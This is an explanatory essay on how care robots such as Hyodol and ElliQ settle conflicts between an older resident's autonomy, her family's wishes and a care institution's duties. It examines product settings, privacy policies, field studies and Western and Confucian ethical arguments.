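# Whose values a care robot follows: personal autonomy and family harmony across cultures

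## What care robots do, and what autonomy and harmony mean in care

A care robot helps a person who needs care. It may lift or steady them, remind them of things, watch for falls, talk with them or keep them company. Most people who live with these robots are old. Most also have relatives with views about how they should live, and many live in care homes whose staff have views too. Engineers have to decide how the robot acts when the older person, the relatives and the staff want different things. Writers on the subject often contrast personal autonomy, which they associate with Europe and North America, with family harmony, which they associate with East Asia.

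Suppose a small bedside robot in a care home reminds an 82-year-old woman every evening to take her blood-pressure tablet. One evening she refuses, saying that the tablet makes her dizzy and she would rather have a good night. She also asks the robot not to tell her daughter, who would only worry. She has mental capacity, which means the legal and clinical ability to make this decision at this time. But her daughter has asked to hear about every missed dose because her mother had a stroke scare last winter, and the home wants to know because its nurses are responsible for the residents' medicines. All three have decent reasons, and what the robot does depends on a program that somebody wrote long before that evening.

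### Care robots in use

Economists who studied Japanese nursing homes sorted care robots into three groups, as Stanford reported in *How robots are easing Japan’s elder care worker shortage* (2026): aids that help staff lift frail people out of bed, robots that help residents walk, bathe or use the toilet, and systems for monitoring and communication, which range from bed sensors to talking companions. *Socially assistive robots and meaningful work* (Voinea and Wangmo, 2025) distinguishes service robots, which assist carers with physical care and monitoring, from companion robots, which talk with people and ease loneliness. The bedside robot in the case fits both of these categories, since it chats with the woman and keeps track of her tablets.

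Japan has the best recent figures. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2026) surveyed care providers from September to November 2025 for *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業*. It found monitoring devices in 47.2% of residential and overnight services, up from 30.0% in fiscal 2022. Bathing aids were in 26.2% of these services, lifting aids in 15.8%, and communication devices, which people picture when they hear "care robot", in 2.9%. The most common care robot in these services is therefore a sensor used only to inform staff about residents.

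Of the providers with monitoring devices, 86.2% had wanted to reduce staff workload and 79.6% to prevent accidents. The ministry also asked what had prompted the purchase. About half of these providers named a proposal from the facility's managers, and a third named one from care staff. The possible answers included executives, subsidies and manufacturers' salespeople, but not residents or their relatives.

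Robots have not replaced care staff either. The economists whose work Stanford described used 2017 data on about 860 nursing homes and found that adopting robots raised the number of care workers by 28%. All of the growth in employment was among people on flexible, often part-time contracts. A home staffed by part-time shifts relies heavily on written records, and if nobody records that a resident refused a tablet, the next shift may never find out.

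Hyodol, a South Korean robot used in private homes, is a soft doll that talks like a small grandchild. Its name contains *hyo*, the Korean word for filial piety. The maker says about 14,500 are in use, according to Malay Mail's *South Korea turns to AI dolls to combat elderly loneliness* (2026). The doll reminds people to eat and take their medication, sings to them, and converses using ChatGPT and scripts that the company's head based on interviews with older people. Users agree beforehand to share certain recordings about their sleep, mood, meals and pain with welfare workers. Children and social workers can also use the doll to send messages and to follow and manage an older person's daily routine remotely, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Companion Robot Hyodol Caring for Elderly Living Alone*.

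ElliQ, an American counterpart, looks like a table lamp with a head that swivels and lights up. Its maker, Intuition Robotics (2026), says thousands of homes use it. The robot starts conversations, reminds people about medication and appointments, and alerts clinicians when a change in someone's condition calls for an assessment. Fierce Healthcare reported in *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ* that Washington State now pays for it through Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, with no cap on the number of eligible users.

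Robots that move around the home are rarer. ABC News reported in *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) that a University of New Hampshire laboratory was testing one, a wheeled robot called Stretch, with a couple in their fifties. Several times a day, it prompted the husband, who has dementia, to exercise, eat lunch or drink water. His wife, who could not find enough home carers, had written to a robotics professor there to ask about robotic dogs.

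Older people and the workers who care for them hope for different things from these machines. Researchers at Kyung Hee University in South Korea surveyed 104 older people and 115 nursing-home workers in August and September 2026, and The Korea Daily reported the results in *Care Robots* (2026). The older people most wanted safety checks while they bathe or use the toilet, and the workers most wanted help moving people. Almost a third of the older people disliked the thought of a robot touching them, and nearly as many feared that they would have fewer visitors. A nurse who recommended Hyodol to one of its users shared that fear, telling the news agency AFP in a report carried by Malay Mail that families might visit less if they felt a device was looking after their parents.

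### Autonomy and the family's part in it

Autonomy is a person's right to make decisions about their own life and have them respected. For example, a therapist may advise a man who has trouble swallowing to eat puréed food. If he understands that he might choke on toast but still wants it, staff who respect his autonomy will make it for him.

Autonomy is different from independence, though people who sell care robots tend to conflate the two. A woman who cannot dress herself has lost some independence, but she keeps her autonomy if she picks the dress. Dor Skuler, the head of Intuition Robotics, told Fierce Healthcare that even one more year of independence at home would make a device worthwhile. A robot might give someone that year by reporting every meal and tablet to her children, but she would then have less autonomy even though she was more independent.

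Relational autonomy is the view that people make their own decisions through relationships, which can support or undermine their ability to do so. Suppose a widow is wondering whether to give up her flat. Her sister goes through the money with her, visits two care homes with her and asks what she would miss. The widow decides to stay, and her sister's help makes the decision more her own. A son who turns cold whenever she mentions staying can weaken her ability to decide for herself without forbidding anything. Relatives matter a great deal on this view, but the widow makes the final decision.

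Family determination is the principle that the family as a unit, not the individual alone, has authority over care decisions. For example, a doctor who finds cancer in a grandfather speaks to his wife and children before speaking to him, and the family decides together on the treatment and how much to tell him. His wishes count in the discussion because he belongs to the family, but he cannot overrule the family by himself. Relatives in many countries decide for people who have lost mental capacity, but family determination gives them authority even when the grandfather's mind is clear.

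Unlike family harmony, filial piety is a duty of children, who owe their parents support, respect and, where needed, gentle correction. A son who pays for his mother's carers, asks her opinion and tells her kindly that she should stop driving at night is fulfilling this duty. In the *Analects*, the sayings of Confucius and his circle, Confucius complains that people call a son filial merely for feeding his parents. People feed their dogs and horses too, he says, and without respect there is no difference. His complaint is relevant to any machine that takes over the feeding. He also advises children to object gently when they think their parents are wrong and, if the parents will not listen, to stay respectful and not go against them. The daughter of the woman with the tablet therefore has a reason to find out about her mother's health and to argue with her, but also a reason to give way in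 the end.

### Harmony and conformity

Harmony is a state of good relations that members of a family or group have reason to protect. For example, two sisters want a camera in their father's room at night, but he hates the idea. All three agree to try a bed sensor without a camera for a month, and they keep having Sunday lunch together.

Classical Chinese texts distinguish harmony (*he*) from sameness (*tong*), and harmony in this sense allows for disagreement, so it doesn't mean obedience. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that the person of good character seeks harmony and not sameness, while the petty person does the reverse. The fullest explanation is in the *Zuo Commentary*, a chronicle from around the fourth century BCE. The Duke of Qi remarks that a certain courtier is in harmony with him, but his minister Yan Ying disagrees, because the courtier only echoes the duke. Yan Ying compares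 harmony to a broth. The cook combines water, vinegar, salt and plums with the fish and meat, adding whatever is lacking and thinning whatever is too strong. Echoing the duke is like seasoning water with more water, which makes a broth no one would eat. A good minister points out the flaws in a plan the duke favours.

On this account, disagreement is part of harmony. If the woman swallows her tablet to avoid a scene, her family has conformity. If she explains that it makes her dizzy, her daughter admits how frightened she was last winter, and a nurse asks the doctor about another dose, the family is much closer to the harmony Yan Ying compared to a broth. It is not obvious which robot would help them reach it. A robot that keeps the refusal secret prevents a quarrel, but the family may never have that conversation. One that reports the refusal at once may start the conversation badly, because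 the mother may feel betrayed.

Yan Ying's example is also limited because it describes a minister and a ruler, and the ruler kept his authority. It supports letting the person of lower rank be heard, but not giving them a right to decide. Whether a resident should have that right, and against whom, is a moral question that the meaning of "harmony" does not settle.

Individualism and collectivism often come up in discussions of autonomy and harmony, but they are measurements of how far people put personal or group goals first. Survey researchers ask many people how strongly they agree with statements (in care, one might be "I would move to the home my children prefer") and average the answers. A country's average does not show what one resident wants, and a woman who puts her family first in nearly everything may still want some privacy about her medication.

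### Manners and authority

Designers can adapt two separate aspects of a care robot to a culture, its manners and its authority settings. Its manners are its greetings, tone and the topics it brings up. Its authority settings determine who makes decisions and who is informed.

*How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes a nursing home in Shenzhen where one robot recites a well-loved poem by Xu Zhimo, another leads tai chi and another plays Chinese chess. Visitors notice manners like these, and an engineer could adapt them well for Leeds by replacing Xu Zhimo with Wordsworth and the chess with dominoes. Those changes would not determine whether a robot reports that a resident has refused medication.

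Who makes the decisions can change just as easily while the robot's manner stays the same, as with ElliQ. Through Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Connect*, a phone app for relatives, a daughter can suggest a reminder, which goes to her mother for approval. With the company's caregiver service, she can set care goals that the robot then promotes in the home, according to The Robot Report's *Intuition Robotics launches ElliQ Caregiver Solution for remote home care* (2025). The company's description of another service, ElliQ Health, lists clinicians, families and the older adult as people who may set such goals. The mother could hear the same friendly voice under any of these arrangements, but she keeps the decision when a suggestion needs her approval and may not when somebody else has set the goal.

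The company also promises, on its questions page for ElliQ, to share certain information with relatives or carers only if the user explicitly instructs the device to do so. This would settle the case of the tablet in the mother's favour if she had never agreed to share anything. But if she agreed in March that her daughter should hear about missed doses, and tonight asks the robot to say nothing, she has given it two conflicting instructions, both explicit, and somebody has to decide which one counts. Hyodol's advance consent raises the same difficulty.

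Although the layers are separate in the design, a robot's manners can still influence a person's decision. *Dual impacts of anthropomorphic relationships with companion robots at home* (Yoon, Lee and Sohn, 2026) found that older Koreans living alone related to the Hyodol doll with emotional warmth and attachment. The company deliberately made the doll seem dependent on its owner, because many older Koreans have spent their lives providing for others and feel empty when nobody needs them. A plea to take a tablet is probably harder to refuse when it comes from a doll that sounds like a grandchild than from a device that looks like a lamp.

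A buyer can judge a robot's manners in a five-minute demonstration but may not see how its authority settings work until someone refuses something. A company can therefore translate the robot's speech, correct its forms of address, add local songs and sincerely call it culturally adapted, even though the robot still handles every refusal by a rule that an engineer wrote with another country's families in mind.

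### Why doing nothing is also a policy

Every robot that hears a refusal has a decision rule, the part of its program that determines what it does when wishes or duties conflict. A designer who hopes to stay out of the family's business still builds in such a rule, even without thinking of it as one. If the robot does nothing when the mother refuses, her wish prevails. That may be the right result, but the robot will respond the same way if she refuses ten evenings in a row.

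A robot also can't always keep a secret by doing nothing. Intuition Robotics lets relatives follow whether the older person is taking their medication. If a daughter's app shows a tick every evening, she will know from a missing tick that her mother skipped a dose. Showing a false tick would be lying, so to keep the mother's secret honestly, the designer would have to hide the record every evening or let the mother decide beforehand whether her daughter sees it. Either choice is a decision about authority.

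Or suppose that the program has no category for refusal and records "missed" whenever the tablet stays in its box. The night nurse takes the entry as a sign of forgetfulness and brings the woman a glass of water, although she had refused the tablet with a clear head.

Even if customers can choose the robot's settings, the designer still has to choose a default for those who never open the settings menu. The designer also has to decide who may change the settings: the resident, the daughter who pays the subscription, or the manager who proposed buying the robot. Leaving out medication reminders would avoid some of these decisions, but it would also remove a function that many people want. Even a robot that only chats may hear a resident mention that she has skipped her tablet, and the designer would have to decide how it responds.

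## Finding the settings that favour the resident, the family or the institution

Six design choices determine most of what happens when a resident, her family and an institution want different things. For each choice, the table gives one option that favours each party. "Favours" here means only that the party gets its way in a disagreement. A setting that favours the resident can still harm her, and one that favours her daughter may be what the resident would have chosen herself.

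| Setting | Favours the resident | Favours the family | Favours the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as the user | The person who lives with the robot | The relative who holds the account | The care home, agency or insurer that runs the account |
| Whose instructions the robot obeys | Others suggest reminders and goals, and she approves them | Relatives set reminders and goals directly | Nurses or clinicians set them from a care plan |
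| How often it challenges a refusal | It accepts the refusal, or asks once more | It asks again, then contacts a relative | It asks until staff mark the task as closed |
| Who receives alerts and recordings | Only people she has chosen, until she changes her mind | Relatives, by default | Staff, by default, on a screen that lists every resident |
| Who can change the data or switch it off | She can see and correct its records and turn it off | A relative can edit the schedule from an app | Staff hold the password and the institution owns the robot |
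| What it says to persuade | Facts, and her own earlier reasons | Her daughter's worries | The doctor's orders or the home's rules |

Most products combine settings from different columns, and one setting can undo another. A resident who is allowed to refuse every reminder may start taking tablets she doesn't want if her daughter's app shows every refusal.

### Where to look in a product's documents

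The definition of "user" usually appears near the top of the terms of use or privacy policy and affects everything after it. CT Asia Robotics, which makes a care robot called Dinsow, promises in its *Data Protection Policy* not to disclose private data without the user's approval. It defines users to include buyers, relatives, and any doctors and carers the robot's owner has approved, and it labels the user "the main caregiver". Read literally, the policy would let a daughter approve the disclosure of her mother's data.

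The verbs in the app's description are a good clue to how the robot handles relatives' instructions. If relatives can "suggest" a reminder, there should be an approval step, which a buyer can ask to see. If they can "set" or "manage" one, the reminder probably takes effect as soon as a relative saves it.

The settings menu is more likely than the privacy policy to show how many times the robot asks again after a resident refuses, near a word such as "snooze" or "escalate". Privacy policies rarely cover refusals. Brochures for insurers and care homes can also help. A seller that promises better "adherence" or "completion" is promising that residents will do more of what the robot proposes, which gives its engineers a reason to make the robot ask again.

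Data sharing takes longer to check because the general promise and its exceptions can be pages apart. Searching for "without notice", "emergency" and "prior authorization" helps, as does reading any annex on health data. Fall alerts, sleep summaries and recordings of what the resident said may all go to different people.

The terms of use generally specify who owns the robot and who may change the account, but they are less likely to cover what happens when a resident unplugs it. If the lost connection alerts a nurse, the resident can't unplug the robot privately.

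Makers rarely publish the sentences their robots use to persuade people, but a buyer can refuse something several times during a demonstration and write down the replies. "Your doctor prescribed this for your blood pressure" gives the resident a reason, while "Your daughter will be so worried" uses the daughter's feelings as pressure, whether or not she agreed to that.

### When somebody else changes the schedule

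Control over the robot's data can give someone more power than the right to issue instructions. If a daughter uses an app to change the time her mother is due to take a tablet from five o'clock to four, the robot announces the new time as a fact.

Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, studied how people interpret a conflict between a robot's information and a user's memory. They showed 176 adults one of four videos each online, filmed from the viewpoint of a fictional user. A robot that manages a whole family's health tells the user to take some medicine at 4 pm, but the user remembers 5 pm. In half of the videos the robot only states its information, and in the other half it explains the change from its records. The researchers also varied how sociable the robot was. Participants imagined themselves as the user, chose when to take the medicine, and gave the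 reason they thought most likely for the mismatch.

Of the 176 participants, 113 chose the robot's time, 53 chose the other time and ten chose neither. The explanation made no statistically significant difference to that choice, but it changed whom people blamed. When the robot gave no explanation, half of the participants thought the user had made a mistake, such as misremembering, and 4.55% thought somebody else had changed the information. When it gave one, 35.23% thought somebody else had changed it. They suggested, for example, that a partner had edited the wrong entry or a child had played with the settings. Of the 35 people who suspected such a change, 12 would still have followed the robot.

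The script probably caused much of that jump, since the robot's explanation mentioned an iPad and a family sharing account, which strongly suggest a relative. The participants were also 41 on average, and none of them had to swallow anything. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how many older residents would defer to a robot at home.

The result for the robot that gave no explanation is still worrying, because a woman who already fears for her memory could take her daughter's unannounced change as another sign of decline. A designer could require the resident's approval for every change, or have the robot tell her who made it and when. The second option is weaker, because many people followed the robot even after it had explained itself. Wang and colleagues also warn that an abusive household member could exploit a shared robot, and they found little research on controlling access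 to robots in homes.

### Hyodol: a doll with several people watching

Hyodol's company page lists a robot "for the elderly", a mobile app "for the guardian" and a web monitoring system "for the institution". The older person gets the doll without the controls, which go to the guardian and the institution.

For *The Robotic Multi-Care Network*, Shin and Jeon (2024) followed the doll through South Korea's welfare system. From 2020 they attended staff training, presentation ceremonies, meetings at health centres and installations in people's homes. They also interviewed company staff, welfare managers, home-visit carers and older users.

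Welfare centres choose who receives a doll. In one case a worker picked a woman in her eighties because her grandson, who lived with her, was about to leave for military service. The worker asked her when she got up, ate, took her medicine and went to bed, so the first schedule came from her. After that, anyone who has registered the doll in the app can change its settings and see how she interacts with it. Carers also choose the entertainment that plays when she presses the doll's ear.

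At least three people normally monitor each user: the home-visit carer, the centre's manager and someone at the company. A carer can add others through a "forwarding" function. Shin and Jeon saw this happen at the home of an 88-year-old woman whose son was wary of the visitors and answered some of their questions for her. He brightened when the company's instructor offered to register him as a co-carer. He could then review her movements and her use of the doll remotely. Shin and Jeon don't mention anyone asking her whether she wanted this. Because the son got his access from a welfare worker, the setting counts as favouring the institution, even though the family benefited.

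The refusals in the study concern the doll itself, which some older people reject because its voice startles them in a quiet house. The instructor advised carers to explain the doll, keep encouraging the person and give her up to three months to get used to it, rather than pass such complaints to the company. By the table's standards, this advice amounts to a very persistent challenge.

The doll persuades mainly through affection. Jung and Kim (2026), in *AI Robots and Dolls for Elderly Care*, give the example "You haven't eaten yet, right? Don't forget your meal!" They argue that people are more likely to comply when reminders also express concern. That is plausible, but they rely on interviews with seven users and did not compare the doll with a plain alarm.

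The welfare centre owns the doll, and the user may not sell it or give it away. She can turn it off, but the carers' app shows disconnected dolls in grey. If clothes cover the motion sensor on its neck, her name may turn red as a signal for carers to check on her, so covering the doll for privacy may prompt a phone call. Public funding usually lasts two fiscal years. Managers then decide whether to look for donations, leave the doll with her without its online service, or take it back.

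The doll shifted some work from one person to another and created new work. Home-visit carers already made two phone calls and one visit a week to each person. With the doll, they also manage the app, sort false alarms from real ones, deal with breakdowns and find a new recipient when a user dies. Some receive alerts after their working hours. Two company employees, who never visit, look for unusual patterns and make phone calls to users, and managers step in when a carer misses an alert. Relatives tell the carer about new medicines so she can update the app. This is sensible, but it means a resident's reminders can change because of a conversation the resident took no part in.

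Some users exploited the monitoring for their own purposes. A social worker recalled a man who recorded a message on his doll saying he wanted to die that day. Staff heard it the next day, couldn't reach him by phone and rushed to his home, where they found he was out feeding the pigeons. They concluded that he had wanted to reach carers who seemed too busy to talk to him.

Shin and Jeon closely describe a few visits, with the company's instructor present. They don't count how often relatives gain access or users object, so their study shows how authority over a robot can shift but not how typical each case is. The doll they observed couldn't hold a two-way conversation. It now chats using ChatGPT, so its recordings may reveal much more about the person at home.

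### ElliQ: consent, with exceptions

ElliQ's documents put the older person first. Under Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Terms of Use* (2023), the user is the older adult registered to use the robot, even when a third party buys the subscription. The company's engineers had argued over whether a relative who paid for the robot should have a claim on its data, and decided that sharing would need the user's consent, according to *Building a companion*, an analysis by Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026). Its seven authors include the company's chief executive and a product lead. The company's code of ethics, in Intuition Robotics' *Building responsible AI*, goes further than the promise on its questions page by requiring the user's permission to be specific as well as explicit.

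Accounts differ slightly on who gives the robot instructions. In *Negotiating independence*, Oitzman and Demaitre (January 2026) reported that the user must consent to any goal that relatives or clinicians recommend. In the August account by Berlinger and colleagues, the robot promotes a relative's goal only after the user agrees, but once she has connected it to health professionals, they set some of the goals, including medication instructions and appointment reminders. If that is right, a mother can block a medication reminder from her daughter but perhaps not the same reminder from her doctor. The company also overrides the user in some cases. For example, the robot won't manage her financial data even if she asks it to.

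The code sets no numerical limit on how often the robot may repeat a suggestion the user has declined. It does limit the robot's daily approaches to the user, and it requires unprompted advice to follow the user's wishes "when possible", which could allow many exceptions. Skuler, the chief executive, told Oitzman and Demaitre that the robot makes contact 45 times a day. He also called it a "digital granddaughter" who nudges people to go for check-ups and screenings.

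In AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, Skuler described a case that shows how consent to an alert can work. A user kept telling ElliQ that she felt unwell, and the robot asked whether it could tell her contact person. She went to an emergency room, where staff treated her for a urinary tract infection that had become sepsis. The outcome was good, but the account comes from the seller and leaves open what the robot would have done if she had kept saying no.

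Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025) gives the company more freedom than its code does. An annex on health information allows the company to tell a relative, a close friend or a named contact, without the user's prior authorisation, whatever is directly relevant to that person's part in her care. The company may also share personal information in an emergency "with or without notice". A user can ask in writing for tighter limits, but in most cases the company doesn't have to agree. The robot may well ask first every time, but the annex seems to permit the company to answer if a user's daughter phones about her mother's tablets.

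Functions that the company promoted in 2026 can share information with more people and organisations. The robot can estimate how well someone manages everyday tasks from a chat about a trip to the market, and Medicaid or long-term care providers can receive the score. Relatives as well as clinicians can receive its "yellow light" alerts about changes in sleep, mood or activity. A user might gladly agree to such alerts in general, but she can't know which gloomy conversation will trigger one, so it is hard for her to give permission as specific as the code requires.

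ElliQ has a power button on its base and goes quiet at night. The company lends the robot to users and charges them $1,500 if they don't return it on time. It keeps their personal information for at least six years after they stop using the service, but promises to delete it if they withdraw their consent, with some legal exceptions. Fortune (2023) reported that one New York user tells ElliQ nothing too personal because she doesn't quite trust a listening device with that information.

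### Buyers, staffing, price and liability as rival explanations

The Korean doll is named after filial piety and lets a circle of people watch over its owner, while the American lamp asks its owner for permission. Cultural differences explain the doll's settings poorly, however. If respect for the family's authority had shaped them, relatives would probably hold the controls, but in the homes that Shin and Jeon visited, the welfare centre held them. Whether filial piety supports this kind of monitoring is a separate moral question.

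Who buys the dolls explains their settings better than national culture does. Shin and Jeon report that public institutions distributed over 90% of the dolls. In any country, an agency responsible for hundreds of people who live alone would want a list of names with the urgent ones in red. Staffing also matters, because two calls and a visit each week leave long gaps that a monitoring app covers cheaply.

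ElliQ allows a better comparison, because the country stayed the same while the customers changed. Intuition Robotics began marketing it to older people and their relatives in 2022 and has since pursued health-care organisations. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company has been expanding its partnerships with managed care organisations, which run many American health plans. Its brochure for these buyers, *ElliQ Health*, offers help with HEDIS and CAHPS, two sets of quality measures for health plans. On a sales page, the company answers questions about "my loved one" and also quotes a director at a New York health plan. American attitudes to autonomy can hardly have changed enough in four years to explain the new alerts and scores. Better language models may explain some of them, since older software would have struggled to assess a person from a chat about shopping.

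Liability concerns probably explain the exceptions in ElliQ's privacy policy. The company states that HIPAA, the American health privacy law, doesn't cover its service but that it tries to follow the law's rules anyway. The clause about telling relatives probably came from those rules rather than from a view of the family. The emergency clause allows the company to share information but doesn't oblige it to, which protects the company either way.

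The company also says that ElliQ is not for people with severe cognitive impairment, and its terms require users to have the judgement to decide whether to rely on it. A company can much more easily promise users the final say if it excludes the people least able to exercise it.

The older person owns neither robot, and the reason is price. A district of Seoul spent 200 million won on 225 dolls, or about 890,000 won each, and many users couldn't afford even the connection fees. ElliQ's maker says its robot is expensive to build, so it lends the machine and charges a $249.99 enrolment fee and a subscription. Because this setting is the same in both countries, a difference between Korean and American values can't explain it.

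Still, the type of buyer doesn't explain everything. New York State piloted ElliQ in 2022, so public money has paid for both robots. The average client of the state's Office for the Aging is an 83-year-old woman on a low income with several chronic conditions, who has a lot in common with Hyodol's users. Yet Skuler told Fortune that ElliQ's users decide what the robot shares and with whom, whereas registering a Hyodol user normally brings in three monitors at once. Possible reasons include culture, privacy law and the aims of the Korean programme, which exists partly to check that people living alone are safe. The claim about ElliQ users' control over sharing also relies on Skuler's word, and he sells the robot.

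Cultural differences are clearest in how the robots talk, but even there they are smaller than they look. Korean engineers built a robot to act like a grandchild, and the chief executive of a company that sells to Americans calls its robot a digital granddaughter.

A cleaner test would keep the robot and the type of buyer the same and change the country. Hyodol's history lists a Korean-American pilot test in New York and an English-speaking prototype, both in 2022. The Robot Report reported that Intuition Robotics and the Tokyo company Kanematsu aimed to launch ElliQ in Japan in 2026, although Intuition Robotics' FAQ still says the robot is available only in the United States. If Japanese families get ElliQ, it would be worth checking whether a daughter's goal still needs her mother's agreement, and who receives the yellow light.

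## Deciding whose wishes should prevail

If a buyer finds that a care robot lets a daughter set her mother's reminders, the buyer still has to decide whether it should. When the mother has mental capacity, some philosophers give her the final say and others give it to her family. On the relational view, what matters is whether a kind of influence helps the mother decide or takes the decision away from her.

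### The case for the resident's own decision

Sorell and Draper (2014) argued in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* that a robot companion should put its user's autonomy above everything else it is meant to promote, including her safety. They were working on ACCOMPANY, a European Union project that adapted the Care-O-bot robot for frail older people living alone.

Their argument starts from how we treat younger adults. A middle-aged man may rely on his daughter for meals and laundry, but that doesn't entitle her to stop him from seeing a new girlfriend she dislikes. Anyone who would treat an 82-year-old differently has to show that old age makes people less able to run their own lives. Stiff knees don't make them less able, and neither does ordinary forgetfulness, since we let forgetful younger people decide for themselves. So an older woman who isn't cognitively impaired has the same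 right as anyone else to make mistakes and take the consequences.

Sorell and Draper list six values for the design of such a robot:

- autonomy, or setting one's own goals and choosing how to pursue them
- independence, or carrying out those choices without needing other people's permission, help or money
- enablement, or having access to the means of carrying them out
- safety, or being able to avoid pain and harm easily
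- privacy, or pursuing one's goals without being watched
- social connectedness, or regular contact with friends and loved ones and safe access to strangers one chooses to meet

For Sorell and Draper, autonomy normally prevails over the other five values, which they don't rank. The main exception is serious danger. For instance, a robot should refuse to drop its user from a balcony, because it can't determine whether she is thinking clearly. But if she would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame, the robot should let her get up without it, and she should be able to turn off its prompts about the frame. Sorell and Draper accept that a fall that is minor at 45 may be serious at 90, but they still want a high threshold for intervening, since almost anything a frail person does carries some risk.

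Autonomy takes priority over social contact because social contact can "empower busybodies", so the user chooses whom she sees. Independence is harder to weigh against autonomy, because a robot might protect it against the user's wishes, for example by refusing to fetch a cup so that she keeps walking. Sorell and Draper suggest that this may be acceptable if she agreed to it when the robot arrived. Their suggestion gives an earlier agreement some authority over a present wish, which matters for anyone who signs up for alerts and later regrets it.

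They also discuss missed tablets. A sensor could alert only the user, who would then be free to take the tablet or not. More generally, they think a robot should not normally report on its user without her permission, though it may sometimes have to report a fall against her wishes.

Sorell and Draper consider the objection that this view is too individualistic. Carers work hard and give up choices of their own, so perhaps an older person should have less freedom to take risks as she comes to depend on others, and her carers should be told more about what she does. Sorell and Draper reply that older people who make their own decisions don't necessarily overburden their carers. They add that their robot is for people with only moderate disabilities, so they need not weigh autonomy against heavy dependence. In their view, carers who want information or a veto have to justify it.

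The second part of that reply limits the scope of the theory without answering the objection. A woman who is moderately disabled today may have a stroke next month, and her daughter would then provide much of her care. The theory also covers people living alone at home. It gives no guidance on nurses who are responsible for a resident's medicines.

### The case for the family

Fan (1997), in *Self-determination vs. Family-determination*, argued that there are two principles of autonomy, a Western one and an East Asian one, and that they are incommensurable, meaning that they share no content against which to measure them. He rejected the view, held by many bioethicists, that the principle of autonomy has the same core everywhere and that cultures only apply it differently.

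Under the Western principle, the patient decides, and the aim is independence. Her own view of a good life determines what is good for her. Under the East Asian principle, the family decides, and the aim is what Fan calls harmonious dependence. The patient's good is objective under this principle, so she can be wrong about it.

Much of the dispute over whose wishes should prevail comes from the disagreement about what is good for her. If her good depends on her own desires and opinions, her relatives can rarely claim to know better, but if it doesn't, people who have known her for fifty years may see it more clearly than she does when she is ill and frightened. This second view also limits what the family may decide. Fan (2000), in *Truth Telling to the Patient*, requires relatives to decide in the patient's best interests, so a son can't appeal to the principle if he refuses an operation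 in order to protect his inheritance.

In the same essay, Fan gave the Confucian reasons for the family's authority. On this view, Heaven places each person in a family that flourishes and suffers as a whole, so one member's illness is a problem for all of them. The sick person should not have to hear bad news from a stranger or sign forms, so a relative deals with the doctor and the family decides what to tell the patient. Fan allowed exceptions, such as a patient who needs to know how long he has left because he must rearrange something very important.

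The Western principle still lets a woman ask her son to decide for her, whereas Fan's principle doesn't let her choose to decide alone, because her wish doesn't cancel her family's authority. A defender of Fan could answer that the right to decide brings its own burden, since she must either use it or openly hand it over, and relatives who might have quietly spared her the decision now need her signature to do so.

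In 2000 Fan left open whether a family may refuse treatment for a competent patient without consulting the patient, and called this the most important unsettled question. He takes a more moderate position in the later *Which Confucianism?*, arguing that the individual and the family both have moral authority over important matters and that each can veto a decision. This rules out both domination by parents and decisions by the individual alone.

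Giving both the patient and the family a veto works well when the decision is whether to do something. An operation, for example, goes ahead only if both agree. Vetoes work less well when somebody has to choose between two courses and neither counts as doing nothing. If a mother wants a robot to keep a secret and her daughter wants to hear it, each can veto what the other wants, so the outcome depends on the robot's default.

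Practice can depart a long way from this moderate version. *Translation of bioethics across cultural borders* (Zhao, Birchley and Huxtable, 2025) reports Zhao's interviews with 35 doctors, nurses, social workers and volunteers who provide palliative care at nine sites in eastern China. All the health professionals tended to some degree to put the family's decision first, even against the patient's wishes. A geriatrician described a 97-year-old man who had said he didn't want a breathing tube if his lungs failed again and doctors thought recovery unlikely. His lungs failed about a month later. His son insisted on doing everything possible, and the man was intubated twice and given a tracheotomy before he died. If patient and family each hold a veto, his refusal should have been enough to prevent this.

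The staff found such cases distressing, especially when a family's decision caused avoidable pain, but they still thought it normal and necessary for families to lead. Zhao and her co-authors did not interview patients or relatives, and they recruited staff partly through colleagues' recommendations. We therefore don't know whether the son thought he was overruling his father or saving him, or how often families overrule patients in this way.

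Ho Chuen Kwan objects to Fan on Confucian grounds. He reads harmony as peaceful cooperation among people with different moral characters, who don't have to agree. He also thinks that, in Confucian teaching, people should do what they believe is right, not what their relatives want. A woman can also have the right to decide and remain close to her family. Fan replies that Kwan is reading liberal individualism into the tradition. But Fan admits that family determination does not appear directly in the classical texts, and defends it as the best account of the family's importance in Confucian teaching as a whole. Kwan's reading fits better with the broth in the *Zuo Commentary*, where the flavours have to differ, although a cook still combines them.

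### When influence becomes pressure

*Some Unresolved Ethical Challenges in Healthcare Decision-Making* describes a relational account in which people develop even their values, plans and decision-making abilities through family and community.

In her doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era* (2022), Shuhong Li applies this relational view to care robots. She criticises designers for interpreting autonomy too individualistically in value sensitive design, a method for building human values into a technology from the start. She offers the relational view to complement that interpretation. She also considers the autonomy of nurses, who use many of these robots and whose freedom to exercise professional judgement affects the quality of care. One caregiver told her that a toileting robot forced people to lie still and rubbed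 their skin, until the staff went back to doing the job themselves.

Shuhong Li points out that a robot can both increase and reduce the same person's autonomy at once. Suppose it stops a confused man from leaving the building. He is safer because the robot has made a decision he could not make safely himself, but he is also less free to decide. A designer who aims only to maximise autonomy would not know whether the robot should stop him.

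Relational autonomy can also be vague enough to excuse pressuring a resident or discounting her wishes. *Autonomy in Japan* (Akabayashi and Nakazawa, 2022) reviewed the Japanese and English literature and found that Japanese writers on relational autonomy usually give no working definition. If relationships are part of autonomy, a son can describe an hour of nagging as support. Some relational accounts also treat autonomy as a matter of degree, which could tempt a designer to give a resident's refusal less weight when she seems tired or upset.

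The view therefore needs a test for bad influence. Ho (2008), in *Relational autonomy or undue pressure?*, asked when a family's part in a medical decision becomes undue pressure. She noted that Western bioethics' strong emphasis on self-determination had led to suspicion of anyone who might influence a patient paternalistically. According to Emory ScholarBlogs' *Family Involvement in Decision-Making* (2017), she urged doctors to promote understanding and support between patients and their families.

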